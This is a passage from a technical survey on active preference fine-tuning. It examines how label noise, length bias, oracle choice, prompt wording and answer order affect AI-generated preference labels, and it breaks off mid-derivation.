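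Anyone who knows the error rate can also correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which $\epsilon$ is the flip rate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

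Here $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the ordinary loss with the label reversed. In the margin-2 batch, this correction changes the average push from −0.14 back to −0.08, its value without label errors. The correction does not identify the wrong labels, which keep about 19% of the weight. It also requires the flip rate among the *selected* pairs, which may differ from the rate measured on randomly drawn pairs.

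Robust losses can reduce performance when the labels are good. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tested a different family of robust variants and found that they performed slightly worse than the baseline at low flip rates and better at high ones.

A systematic bias depends on the content of the answers. If the oracle always prefers the longer answer, more data doesn't help, because the model minimizes the loss by ranking the answers wrongly whenever the shorter one is better. A correction based on one overall flip rate doesn't fit errors that depend on content. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) treats these errors as a separate problem, which it calls "content-aware" noise, and proposes a method that targets specific biases such as length.

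In an active loop, the effect of a labelling bias depends on what the model already prefers. Suppose the first round of labels teaches the model to prefer longer responses. In the next round, the pairs with the largest margins are those whose responses differ greatly in length, so the margin rule selects them. The oracle agrees with the model on these pairs, so each label has a weight of only 0.12 and changes little, and the labelling budget is used to confirm a mistake. If the model initially prefers shorter responses, the biased labels contradict it, each with a weight of 0.88, and they all push it towards longer responses.

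### What happens when researchers flip labels

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, after flipping labels either at random or selectively to bias the data towards shorter answers. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the trained model's implicit rewards ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

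| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the model's score by one point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by almost twelve and left the model barely better than guessing. The model did better at 20% than at 10% in both columns, so small differences are probably noise, but the gap between the columns is much too large to be noise. Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. When 20% of labels were flipped by length, it fell to 49.2%, five points below plain DPO.

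Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of errors matters and their type doesn't. This looks like the opposite result, but the two are compatible if the damage comes from errors that all favour the same feature of the text. None of their three artificial oracles consistently favours any feature. Two of them err more on close pairs, but those errors still go in both directions.

Random flips at moderate rates do limited harm in most of these experiments. In the study by Gao and colleagues, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points as long as errors stayed below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a gentler decline on a planning task, with DPO's win rate falling from 83.0% at 10% flips to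 79.6% at 30%. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, plain DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% without flips to 55.2% at 40%.

A drop of a few points can matter because the largest selection gain in the APL study was only six points. If random errors lowered an active run's score by three points more than its random control's, they would cancel half of that gain. These experiments train on fixed datasets, so they cannot show whether the two runs would lose different amounts.

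### Preparing for the worst oracle

One can train against the worst oracle within some distance of the one in use, without assuming a particular kind of error. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) do this in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*. The current model generates the answers, as in an active loop, but the pairs are not actively selected.

The method models an oracle as a function that gives the probability of choosing one answer over the other for each pair. It defines an uncertainty set containing every oracle whose probability differs from the available oracle's by at most $\rho$ on each pair. If the available oracle picks an answer in one pair 70% of the time and $\rho$ is 0.1, the set allows probabilities from 60% to 80% for that answer. Training minimises the highest expected loss that any oracle in the set could cause.

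This worst case turns out to have a simple form. For a pair with absolute margin $M$, the loss if the oracle contradicts the model exceeds the loss if it agrees by exactly $M$. Shifting the oracle's probability by $\rho$ therefore raises the expected loss by at most $\rho M$. Averaged over pairs of answers sampled from the current model,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)|\,\big].$$

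The extra term is $\rho$ times the average absolute margin. With $\rho = 0.1$, it adds 0.2 for a pair at margin 2 and 0.02 for a pair at margin 0.2. APL selects pairs with large margins, so by this measure it selects the pairs on which a misspecified oracle can do the most damage. Training on the robust objective shrinks margins, which keeps the model close to its reference.

Li and colleagues tested the objective on a small synthetic problem, with 12 fixed answers per prompt and seven parameters in the trained policy. The training oracle was an ideal oracle plus a bias towards a style feature, applied only where style conflicted with true quality. The table gives the results for a bias of up to 0.075, averaged over ten seeds. Lower is better in the two loss columns.

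| Training method | Loss under the ideal oracle | Loss under the worst oracle | Average absolute log-ratio difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary with a tuned penalty for leaving the reference | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust method had the lowest worst-case loss for every seed and every size of bias. But that loss, 0.6931, is the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a model that gives each answer a 50% chance. The robust policy is insensitive to the oracle because it has learned almost nothing from it. Ordinary training also learned little, with an average implicit margin of only about 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. A standard penalty for moving away from the reference policy did nearly as well as the robust objective in the worst case. When Li and colleagues required the policy to keep its true reward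 within 0.001 of ordinary training's, the best setting used only a fortieth of the full robustness penalty.

The experiment's results match the theory, but they are weak evidence about real oracles. Li and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they knew its maximum size and could set $\rho$ to match. For a real oracle, $\rho$ is unknown and may vary widely between pairs. The theory also assumes that the available oracle is never close to certain about any pair, and that $\rho$ is smaller than the oracle's distance from certainty. GPT-4 repeated its label on more than 90% of pairs in the APL test, so it was probably near certainty on many of them. An oracle that always prefers the longer answer can differ from the ideal by almost 1 on some pairs, which is far outside any set the theory allows. The experiment also used a small language model to supply the candidate answers and reference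 scores, but did not fine-tune it.

### Errors in active learning experiments

Testing whether active selection makes label errors more harmful requires comparing active and random selection with the same errors. Uy (2026) made this comparison in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, using small classifiers on three tables of numerical data, with 100 seeds per condition. The active method selected the examples closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Errors were either equally likely on all examples or more likely on hard ones, at average rates of up to 30%.

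With clean labels, active selection improved average accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points. On a breast cancer dataset, errors concentrated on hard cases reduced this advantage by about one point more than uniform errors did at most of the error rates tested. On the other two datasets Uy found no reliable difference between the two kinds of error, and the average advantage stayed positive even at 30% errors. Uy also compared errors on hard cases with uniform errors at a rate that gave the active run about as many wrong labels, and found that errors on hard cases did no more harm, and less on one dataset.

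These classifiers use the same logistic loss as DPO, but the active method selects examples with small margins, where right and wrong labels have nearly equal gradient weights. The gradient argument therefore predicts no extra harm per error, and the result is consistent with this. The result doesn't test APL's margin rule, which selects pairs with large margins.

In *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026) adapted an image model with a DPO-style loss, using comparisons chosen where the model's outputs disagreed most. Flipping 5% of the labels made almost no difference, and flipping 20% reduced the improvement over the unadapted model from 10.6 points to about 8. They didn't repeat the noisy runs with random selection, so the result shows that active preference training can tolerate random errors, but not how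 those errors affect its advantage over random selection.

Artificial errors may also be too simple. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* that simulated annotators may miss the kinds of mistakes real ones make, so they tested eight active learning methods on labels from real crowdworkers.

A researcher with a working APL setup could study the effect of wrong labels without a second oracle by adding artificial errors. Flipping 10% of the oracle's labels in both the active and the random run would show how random mistakes change the gain from active selection. Flipping the same number in favour of the longer answer would show the effect of a bias towards length.

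## Choosing the oracle model

An active preference study can take its labels from a closed model, an open-weight model or a reward model. A closed model such as GPT-4 runs only on its owner's service, usually for a fee per call, while an open-weight model runs on the researcher's own hardware. Both follow a written prompt, so a researcher can tell them to prefer short summaries or positive reviews. A reward model takes no such instructions. It scores each answer separately, using the standard of quality it learned in training, so the order of the answers cannot affect which one scores higher and becomes the preferred one. It also gives the same answer almost exactly the same score every time.

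| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Reward model with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a new labelling instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probabilities behind a label | Depends on the service | All available | Gives a score instead |
| Same version in five years | Up to the owner | Yes, if someone keeps the files | Yes, if someone keeps the files |
| Main cost | Price per call | Hardware | Hardware, often much less |
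| Rules on training with its labels | Terms of service | Licence | Licence |

### Versions, prices and licences

OpenAI kept gpt-4-1106-preview, the oracle in the first APL study, available for 28 months, which gave other researchers 20 months after the paper appeared to repeat the experiments with the same oracle. The GPT-4 version in the human study by Rafailov and colleagues was available for about three years. Some hosted models can also change while they are still available. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 models as oracles and warns that the hosted versions may change, so nobody can count on reproducing the labels exactly.

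If the labels are published, other researchers can retrain on the same pairs, but a new selection rule would pick pairs that the old oracle never labelled. Melikidze and colleagues avoided this by having an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, score all 30 answers to every prompt before any pairs were selected. Those scores are enough to label any of the 435 possible pairs for a prompt, so they could compare many selection rules without calling the oracle again. The scoring took about as much computing time as generating the answers. This method works only for a fixed pool of answers. In APL the model in training writes new answers every round, so the oracle has to stay available.

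Results can vary even when the weights are kept. Melikidze and colleagues ran DPO five times with the same data and random seed, and the mean benchmark score varied with a standard deviation of 0.004 because of rounding and other effects of the hardware and software. That is small compared with their selection gains of 0.07 to 0.08. To let others repeat the labelling, researchers should also record the prompt template, the inference software and the numerical precision.

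The oracle's price matters less for training labels than for evaluation. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries with GPT-4 cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, compared with 67 cents for a human label. The GPT-4 estimate covered two calls with the summaries in opposite orders, each using 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning. At that rate, the 46,000 training labels in the first APL study would cost about $2,600, and its 295,000 evaluation comparisons about $17,000. Researchers can therefore often afford a better oracle for training labels than the total study budget suggests.

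Open weights also give access to the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. If an oracle answers "A", these probabilities show whether it gave A 99% or 55%. Without them, it takes many calls to estimate how confident the oracle is in a label. Closed services differ in how many token probabilities they return, and some return none. The scoring method that Melikidze and colleagues chose needs these probabilities because it averages the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability of each.

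Licences can rule out a candidate. Closed providers' terms commonly restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, which matters to anyone who plans to release a fine-tuned model. Open-weight models can have restrictions too. Of the 30 that generated answers for Melikidze and colleagues, 13 had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which allow almost any use. Most of the others had their developer's own licence, and Cohere's Command A allowed only non-commercial use. Checking the licences of the models that generate the answers is at least as important as checking the oracle's, because DPO trains on the text of the answers, while the oracle contributes only one bit per pair.

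### Agreement with people, model by model

The usual measure of label quality is how often the oracle picks the answer that a person picked. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new training method, reports this measure in an appendix for ten models on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The table shows what percentage of human choices each model matched, for eight of the ten. In the three middle columns, the model compared the two answers directly, and the results are averaged over both orders. In the last column, it scored each answer separately, and the results are averaged over the three datasets.

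| Oracle | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Separate scores, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 65.7 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 67.4 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 68.5 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 67.8 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 72.8 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 78.4 |
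| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 72.9 | 73.7 | 55.6 | 76.3 |

Random guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 pairs, each single-dataset figure has a margin of error of about three points, so many of the gaps could be due to chance. Larger models usually did better. Qwen2 improved by about five points on every dataset between 7 and 72 billion parameters, but Gemma-2 improved by only about one between 9 and 27 billion. On harmlessness, the larger Mistral model scored 12 points lower than the smaller one.

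When the models compared answers directly, GPT-4, the only closed model in the table, was the best on helpfulness and level with Llama-3.1 405B on summaries. But on harmlessness it did little better than guessing, and a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters beat it by 12 points. When the models scored each answer separately, GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness rose to 79%, but Llama-3.1 405B beat it on all three datasets. The best model therefore depends on the prompt format, so researchers should test each candidate with the prompt that will produce the training labels.

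Two Llama-3 models have no result on harmlessness because their safety training made them return too many invalid judgements. This could be a serious problem in an active run because, if the selection rule favours prompts about dangerous subjects, a larger share of the selected pairs will lack labels than in a random test sample.

Agreement rates from different datasets are not comparable. Melikidze and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B matched human choices on 62.7% of comparisons from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. That is lower than most of the figures for Qwen2 7B in the table, though Qwen3-235B is newer and more than 30 times as large. The difference probably comes more from the response pairs and the people who judged them than from the models.

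### Better labels and better models

An oracle that agrees more often with people should produce a better fine-tuned model, but the improvement can be small. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries where the human annotators were confident of their choice. The large model matched the human choice on 78.0% of pairs, the small one on 73.8% and the extra-small one on 62.7%. The researchers then trained the same starting model twice, once with labels from the large oracle and once with labels from the extra-small one. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time with the large oracle and 68% with the extra-small one. Although the two oracles differed by 15 points in agreement with people, the three-point difference in win rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

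The training recipe may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues fitted a reward model to tens of thousands of labels before training the language model. The reward model fitted to the large oracle's labels matched 74.2% of held-out human choices, and the one fitted to the extra-small oracle's labels matched 66.4%, so the gap between the oracles had already halved at this stage. The extra-small oracle's reward model was also more accurate than the labels it had learned from, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Fitting a model to many labels averages out random errors. An active run has only a few hundred labels, so errors average out less and a weak oracle would probably do more damage.

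How labels are used in training also matters. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues skipped the reward model and had the extra-small oracle score answers directly during reinforcement learning. The resulting model had a 74% win rate against the starting model, higher than the model trained with the large oracle and a reward model. In a direct comparison, evaluators preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with the same extra-small oracle and a reward model.

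Small improvements in agreement can sometimes accompany noticeable improvements in the trained model. When Lee and colleagues changed only the large oracle's prompt, agreement rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with the new prompt's labels to those from the model trained with the old prompt's labels 59% of the time. But the reward model behind the better summaries was less accurate on held-out human choices, at 74.2% against 77.9%. The human evaluations are also noisy. With the same labelling set-up, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time in the main experiment but 67% in this one. A single pair of runs can't establish how much better an oracle has to be before the trained model noticeably improves.

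Few studies change only the oracle. He et al. compared four reinforcement learning methods in two set-ups with different oracles. In the first, Qwen2 72B judged the answers of a Qwen2 model during training, and GPT-4 Turbo evaluated the results. In the second, Qwen3-32B judged the answers of a Qwen2.5 model, and GPT-5.1 evaluated the results. Their own method, DAR, had the highest average win rate in both set-ups, and PPO had the lowest. GRPO led RLOO by 85.2% to 83.5% in the first set-up but trailed it by 75.2% to 76.7% in the second. This reversal can't be attributed to the oracle, because the trained model and the evaluation judge also changed, but it suggests that leads of one or two points are fragile. None of these runs used active selection.

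### A benchmark leader that gave worse models

An easier way to choose an oracle is to look up its score on a benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues tested four candidates on RewardBench 2, which measures whether a judge or reward model scores good answers above bad ones. Three were open-weight language models given the same scoring prompts, and the fourth was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that had the highest score on the benchmark at the time.

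| Category | Skywork 8B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all six | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.706 |
| Focus | 0.983 | 0.792 | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Precise instructions | 0.656 | 0.369 | 0.343 | 0.437 |
| Maths | 0.770 | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.683 |
| Safety | 0.967 | 0.931 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| Factuality | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.787 | 0.692 |
| Ties | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.866 |

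The Skywork model scored highest by almost ten points, with a small fraction of Qwen3-235B's parameters. Yet in early experiments, training on its labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, and Melikidze and colleagues chose Qwen3-235B instead. They don't report the size of the drop, the number of runs or the selection rule. The result suggests that the top-scoring model can be a poor choice of oracle, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

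The result is still surprising, because Melikidze and colleagues also say that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with downstream performance. The breakdown by category offers one possible explanation. About 84% of the Skywork model's lead over Qwen3-235B comes from two categories, focus and precise instructions. The Skywork model was slightly behind on factuality and on ties, the category that tests how a judge handles answers of similar quality. If following an exact instruction rarely decided which answer in a training pair was better, much of the lead would have been irrelevant. The reward model may also give high scores to some kinds of bad answer that a pool of 30 very different models produces but the benchmark doesn't contain. The scale of its scores is an unlikely cause, because the published pipeline uses only their order to decide the label.

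A high correlation across many judges does not rule out a failure like this one. Scores between 0.3 and 0.8 can separate poor judges from good ones even if they are little help in choosing between two good ones. A researcher can use the benchmark to discard weak candidates and then test the rest by training on their labels.

Such a test can be small. Melikidze and colleagues found that models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Repeating the selection and training with five seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.006 in the mean benchmark score. With three runs per oracle, the difference between two oracles would have a standard error of about 0.005, so a true difference of 0.01 would be near the limit of what the test could detect. Every candidate oracle should label the same pairs, and none should judge the trained models.

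The test should include a baseline with no oracle. For each prompt, Melikidze and colleagues took an answer from Qwen3-32B as the preferred one and an answer from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised the mean benchmark score by 0.137, against 0.127 and 0.120 for their two best selection rules, which used Qwen3-235B's labels. The lead came from AlpacaEval 2.0. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the baseline was slightly behind the better of the two rules, at 0.077 against 0.083. It also did badly with two other preference losses and as training data for reward models. But for DPO on common tasks, an oracle adds little if its labels can't beat this baseline.

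The effect of changing the oracle probably also depends on the selection rule. On Qwen3-235B's five-point scale, the preferred and rejected answers differed by 2.8 points on average under one of the rules that seek a large quality gap. They differed by about 1.0 under random selection and by less than 0.3 under a bandit rule that looks for two strong answers. Most competent oracles should agree on a pair that is almost three points apart, but another oracle could easily reverse the label on a pair that is 0.3 points apart. The bandit rule's results should therefore depend much more on the choice of oracle.

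### Length bias and generous ratings

An overall agreement rate counts all mistakes equally, but in Cho and colleagues' experiments, mistakes that all favoured one feature of the text did much more harm than random ones. Length is the best-studied such feature. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of texts that a small model had written for the same prompt. They used only three prompts, for a travel blog post, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. When one text was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer texts may have been better, so this alone doesn't prove a bias.

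Saito and colleagues therefore compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with human choices in a dataset of conversations. They defined the bias as

$$b = P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the shorter answer}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the longer answer}),$$

where an error is any disagreement with the human label. A positive value means that the oracle leans further towards long answers than people do, and zero means that it errs equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. If GPT-4 had disagreed with people on 10% of the pairs in which they chose the longer answer, it would have disagreed on about 43% of those in which they chose the shorter one.

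Two oracles with the same agreement rate can have very different length biases. Suppose people choose the longer answer in half of all pairs. Oracle A disagrees with them on 30% of pairs, whichever answer they chose. Oracle B disagrees on 10% of pairs when people chose the longer answer and on 50% when they chose the shorter one. Both oracles match people 70% of the time, but A has a length bias of 0 and B has a length bias of 0.40. A is likely to be much better for training.

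The measure ignores how much longer one answer is, so Saito and colleagues advise also plotting agreement against the difference in length. In their test of creative texts, the length preference varied in strength from prompt to prompt, so subtracting a fixed penalty for length would not remove it. Its direction can vary too. They cite a study in which GPT-4 favoured *shorter* summaries on some criteria, whereas Rafailov and colleagues found that it preferred longer summaries than people did. Both models are now old, and their figures can't be applied to current ones, but anyone with a few hundred human-labelled pairs can calculate $b$ for a new candidate.

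Oracles also differ in how generously they rate. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.3-70B rate the quality of user prompts in two samples of 30,000 training examples. Qwen rated far more of them "excellent", while Llama spread its ratings more evenly. Djuhera and colleagues took this as a reason to use Llama, but they had no human ratings for comparison, and evenly spread ratings aren't necessarily correct. The models rated prompts rather than answers, so this is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

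A generous oracle that raises both answers' scores equally doesn't change the preference label unless both scores reach the top of a coarse scale and tie. A tie gives no label, and these ties occur mostly between two good answers. Selection rules that favour strong answers would therefore lose the most labels.

### Open versus closed

Open-weight models have some advantages that don't depend on how capable they are. Researchers can keep the exact version, read all the token probabilities and label a whole pool of answers without paying for each call. They can also fine-tune the oracle, for example on a few hundred human labels from the same task. These advantages matter especially in an active study, because repeating it with a different selection rule requires labelling new pairs.

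Size, training and the question format explain the measured differences in label quality better than whether a model is open or closed. The largest gap in agreement that Lee and colleagues found, 15 points, was between two closed models from the same family. The difference in generosity that Djuhera and colleagues reported was between two open-weight models of about the same size. In the results of He and colleagues, GPT-4 ranks from first to seventh among the eight models in the table, depending on the dataset and the question format.

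He and colleagues also measured how closely the models' scores for individual answers agreed. Qwen2 72B's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-4's and 0.79 with Llama-3.1 405B's, but only 0.69 with a trained reward model's. The three other open-weight models also matched GPT-4 more closely than they matched the reward model. Part of this gap may arise because prompted models choose from a few whole numbers, while a reward model gives finely graded scores. Still, a researcher who wants a second oracle that scores answers differently may learn more by adding a reward model than another prompted model, open or closed.

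Capability can still be a good reason to choose a closed model. The result for Llama-3.1 405B doesn't show that open-weight models match the best closed models of their time, because Llama-3.1 came out in July 2024 and was compared with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. On difficult tasks, such as checking long proofs or specialist medical answers, a weaker oracle may be unable to identify the right answer, and fixing its version would only make the wrong labels reproducible. For summaries, everyday dialogue and similar tasks, an open-weight model is the better default. A closed model is worth its drawbacks for these tasks if it produces clearly better fine-tuned models in a small training test. Researchers who choose one should save every pair, label and token probability before its owner retires it.

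## Wording the prompt and reading out the preference

Unless the oracle is a reward model, its labels depend on a written prompt and on the rule that turns its output into a preference. These involve several choices, which researchers often group together as "the prompt". Some choices change what "better" means, so some labels should change too. Others change only the form of the question, so if a label changes, it is wrong in one of the two versions.

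| Choice | Example | Effect on the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Ask for the most helpful answer, or for the most helpful short answer | Can change it |
| Paraphrase | Write "better" or "of higher quality" | None |
| Answer order | Show one answer first, or the other | None |
| Reasoning | Ask for an explanation before the verdict | None, though it may help the oracle find it |
| Examples | Add a few pairs with their labels | None, unless the examples imply new criteria |
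| Ties | Allow "tie", or force a choice | Removes the label from close pairs |
| Format | Compare two answers, or score each separately | None, if the criteria stay the same |

If two paraphrases of a prompt produce different labels on 10% of pairs, at least one label is wrong for each of those pairs, so the paraphrases' average error rate is at least 5%. Low disagreement doesn't imply low error, because both paraphrases can produce the same wrong label.

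### Changing the criteria

Lee and colleagues tested how much detail about the criteria an oracle needs. In their base prompt for summaries, they asked only which of two was better. In their detailed prompt, they defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as instructions for human annotators do. They also tested adding worked examples and having the oracle reason before giving its verdict. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the large PaLM 2 oracle matched human choices.

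| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Base with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Base with two examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed with two examples | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |

Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. No prompt was best on all three tasks. The detailed criteria raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 points and made almost no difference on the other two.

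Two prompts can have similar agreement rates but give different labels. If the detailed prompt corrected 6% of the labels on summaries and introduced errors in another 4.7%, agreement would rise by the same 1.3 points, but more than a tenth of the labels would have changed. To measure the effect of a prompt, researchers have to compare the labels pair by pair.

The comparison of trained models in the previous section used two of these prompts. The prompt for the winning model added both the detailed criteria and the reasoning, so the model's 59% win rate can't be credited to either one. Part of the preference was for length, since the win rate fell to 55% after Lee and colleagues adjusted for the length of the summaries.

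*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a set-up closer to an active loop. At every training step, the current model writes two answers and an oracle picks one, though no acquisition function chooses which pairs to label. The paper reports that instructions in the oracle's prompt easily control the feedback. This helps anyone who wants a model with a particular style, but it also means that a careless change to the criteria can redirect the training.

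More recently, Melikidze and colleagues split the criteria into separate prompts. Their oracle scores each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and prefers the answer with the higher average. Weighting the four aspects equally is itself a choice, and it can change which answer wins. If one answer scores 5, 2, 3 and 5 and another scores 3, 5, 5 and 3, the second wins by 4.0 to 3.75. If helpfulness and instruction following counted double, the first would win by about 4.2 to 3.7.

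A study of active preference fine-tuning that changes the criteria in the labelling prompt tests whether the gain from active selection carries over to another goal. That may be useful to know, but a different gain under different criteria doesn't show that the original result was fragile. Testing robustness to the prompt requires keeping the criteria fixed and changing only the wording or format.

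### Asking the same question in other words

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often models change their verdict when only the prompt's wording changes. They tested 25 models on 880 items from four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant passage and choosing the better answer. They wrote five prompt templates per task and used two for each item. In the preference task, one template asks which response "is better" and another asks which "is of higher quality".

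A model can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so every template was sent twice. The effect of rewording is the model's agreement with itself on the same template minus its agreement across the two templates. Averaged over models, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for facts, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance.

The preference result is the most relevant to an oracle. In a batch of 128 labels, a difference of 4.5 points means that about six more labels change than if the same prompt were repeated. Models vary widely around the average, as these six examples show. The first three columns of figures are percentages of pairs, or differences between those percentages in points.

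| Model | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, two wordings | Cost of rewording | 95% interval for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6 | 99.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 to 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.8 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 to 4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.6 | 95.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 to 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.5 | 89.6 | 8.1 | 3.8 to 12.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.8 | 84.6 | 13.1 | 7.7 to 19.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.7 | 76.9 | 6.5 | 2.3 to 11.5 |

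The drop in agreement differs slightly from the gap between the two agreement columns because it is calculated from only one of the two answer orders. The choice of model clearly matters, since rewording the prompt made almost no difference to Gemma's labels but changed many of Llama 4 Scout's.

Low repeatability can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose an oracle picks answer A with probability $p$ under one template and $q$ under the other. The agreement across templates is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and subtracting it from the average agreement within each template leaves

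$$\text{cost of rewording} = (p-q)^2.$$

If a new wording moves the probability that the oracle picks A from 0.1 to 0.9, the squared change is 0.64. A move from 0.5 to 0.7 gives only 0.04, although the oracle's usual answer changes from undecided to A. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret this measure for a model that agrees with itself on less than 90% of items, which excludes Qwen3 8B. They ran all but one of the models at temperature zero, where most probabilities should be near 0 or 1.

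The evidence for a substantial average effect on preference labels is weaker than the individual results suggest. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped models by company in the main analysis because models from the same company may share sensitivities. The average drop on the preference task was still reliably above zero, but they couldn't establish that it exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important.

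The design limits what an active study can conclude from these numbers. Each item received only one pair of templates, so the results can't show which template is most stable. No independent person or model checked that the paired templates call for the same judgement. None of the preference templates names any criteria, so the meaning of "better" is left to each model. A prompt with clear criteria may be more stable, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also includes no OpenAI models.

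The choice of pairs also matters, because an acquisition function may select pairs that are much harder to judge than those in the preference task. That task uses only pairs with a clear majority among human annotators, who were unanimous on about three quarters of them.

Yagubyan used harder pairs and found a larger effect. On ten questions, two small OpenAI models compared the same answers 20 times with each of two prompts. Switching prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Because the sample is very small, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, and even that is too narrow because both models judged the same ten questions.

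Some of the five changes may also be due to chance. If an oracle picks one answer 55% of the time, two sets of 20 calls with the *same* prompt will produce opposite majorities about 30% of the time. The experiment didn't include a repeat of the original prompt as a control.

The test also changes more than the wording, although Yagubyan describes the prompts as semantically equivalent. The original prompt asks for a judgement on overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness. The other drops this list, asks which answer better satisfies the request, and tells the model to think step by step. Any of these changes could have altered the verdict. The result is a good reason to test a prompt before using it, but 25% is not a usable estimate of how often paraphrasing alone changes a label.

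### Showing both orders

The order in which answers are shown can change a large share of preference labels, though it should have no effect. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the oracle chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The large PaLM 2 model did this on 18% of pairs, the small one on 21% and the extra-small one on 56%. In these cases, the large model chose the first position 94% of the time and the extra-small model chose the second 99% of the time, so a correction built for one oracle could make another's bias worse.

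Randomising the order, as Muldrew and colleagues did, doesn't correct these labels. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the oracle's probabilities for each choice over both orders and used the result as the label.

The average gives the right label if position has a constant effect. Suppose the oracle's preference for answer A over answer B, without any position effect, is $d$ on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, and appearing first adds $b$ to an answer's score. The average probability of choosing A is

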